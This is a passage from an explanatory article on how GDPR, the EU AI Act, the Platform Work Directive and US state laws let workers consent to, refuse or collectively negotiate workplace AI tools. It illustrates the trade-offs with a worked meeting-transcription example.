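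Even when a worker's consent is doubtful, an employer can collect her data on another legal basis, for instance that he needs it to fulfil the employment contract, or that he has a legitimate interest which her interests do not outweigh. He may then stop asking for her consent, which can feel like a loss to a worker who wanted to be asked, but he has to defend his reasons instead of pointing to her signature. A hospital could probably use such a basis to justify recording who overrode an overdose warning, but it would find it much harder to justify filming every nurse's face.

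A works council's agreement does not remove these protections either. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German company's transfer of staff records to Workday, a cloud-based personnel system. It held that a works agreement about employees' data must meet the GDPR's general requirements. The Federal Labour Court then awarded €200 to the employee who had sued, because the company had transferred more data than its works agreement allowed. The call-centre worker whose colleagues outvote her would keep the same rights, although awards of €200 will deter few employers.

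American law can accept a signature as consent much more readily than European law does. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get a written release before they collect fingerprints or scans of people's faces. Employers can make signing the release a condition of the job, which European regulators would treat as a sign that the consent was not free. Since January 2026, Illinois has also required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, but workers have no general right to refuse. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to restrict employers' reliance on software when they discipline or dismiss people, but the governor vetoed it.

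### Bans that apply even with consent

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some workplace uses of AI even when workers consent. Since February 2025 it has prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The call-centre worker's employer breaks the law if he scores her with software that infers her mood from her voice, even if she signed a form and did not mind. He may still measure how long her calls last.

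The Act treats most other AI for hiring, assigning and evaluating workers as "high-risk", which it regulates but does not ban. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, but this does not entitle them to refuse it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

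The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. It prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether she will join a union. Platforms also may not collect data about her when she is neither working nor offering to work. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The directive's preamble says that platforms should not rely on workers' consent to process their data at all. A rider might, for example, have to tap "I agree" before the app will show her any deliveries. The directive does not protect an office worker whose employer is not a platform, even if her boss uses similar software.

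### One transcription tool under three rules

The drawbacks of these approaches are easiest to compare by looking at a single tool. Suppose an office of 40 people could have AI transcribe its meetings. Thirty-four would like it, and six do not want a machine to record what they say.

With an individual right to refuse, anyone at a meeting could have the transcription switched off. If each meeting brings together five people at random, the chance that none of the six is among them is

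(34 × 33 × 32 × 31 × 30) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.42.

Six people would therefore stop the transcription of about 58 per cent of meetings. Each of them would also have to object in front of colleagues who wanted it. The employer could let them stay away from transcribed meetings instead, but then they would miss decisions. A right to refuse works much better for a tool that people use separately, such as a chatbot for drafting letters, because one person's refusal hardly affects anyone else.

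A works council with a collective right to approve the tool could accept it on condition that the company deletes transcripts after a week and never uses them in performance reviews. These terms would protect all 40 people, including those too nervous to object. But the 34 would have to wait for the negotiations to finish, and might not get the tool if the council rejected it. If the council accepted it, the six would have to put up with being recorded unless the agreement exempted them.

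A ban would spare the six from objecting and the company from negotiating. It would also take transcripts away from a deaf colleague who relied on them to follow the discussion. Lawmakers could add an exception for her, but employers might stretch it to cover other uses.

| Rule | Cost to workers who want the tool | Cost to employers |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse | Little for a tool people use alone, but colleagues can block a shared one | They may have to run two ways of working |
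| Collective right to approve | A delay, and no tool if their representatives reject it | Negotiations, and limits on how they use the data |
| Ban despite consent | They lose the tool even if it would suit them | They lose any legitimate benefit of the tool |

A ban therefore makes most sense where few workers would miss the tool and many could not safely refuse it. Tools that infer emotions to grade people fit that description well. A collective agreement that exempts people with strong objections would suit meeting transcription better than a ban. A right to refuse would be enough for the quota worker, if her company could not fine her or mark her down for exercising that right. She could keep asking the assistant the questions she finds useful and stop making up others to meet her quota.

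The translator would gain little from any of these rules, because nobody orders her to use software. A minimum rate like the screenwriters' would help her more. Since 2022, European Commission guidelines have allowed some self-employed people who work alone to bargain collectively over pay and conditions without breaching competition law.

A right to refuse AI doesn't help the worker whose employer banned her chatbot, and a works council might side with the employer. Her best protection may be disability law. An EU directive from 2000 requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled staff unless it would be a disproportionate burden. If her dyslexia counts as a disability, her employer may have to offer her a secure version of the chatbot or something else that helps her as much with email.
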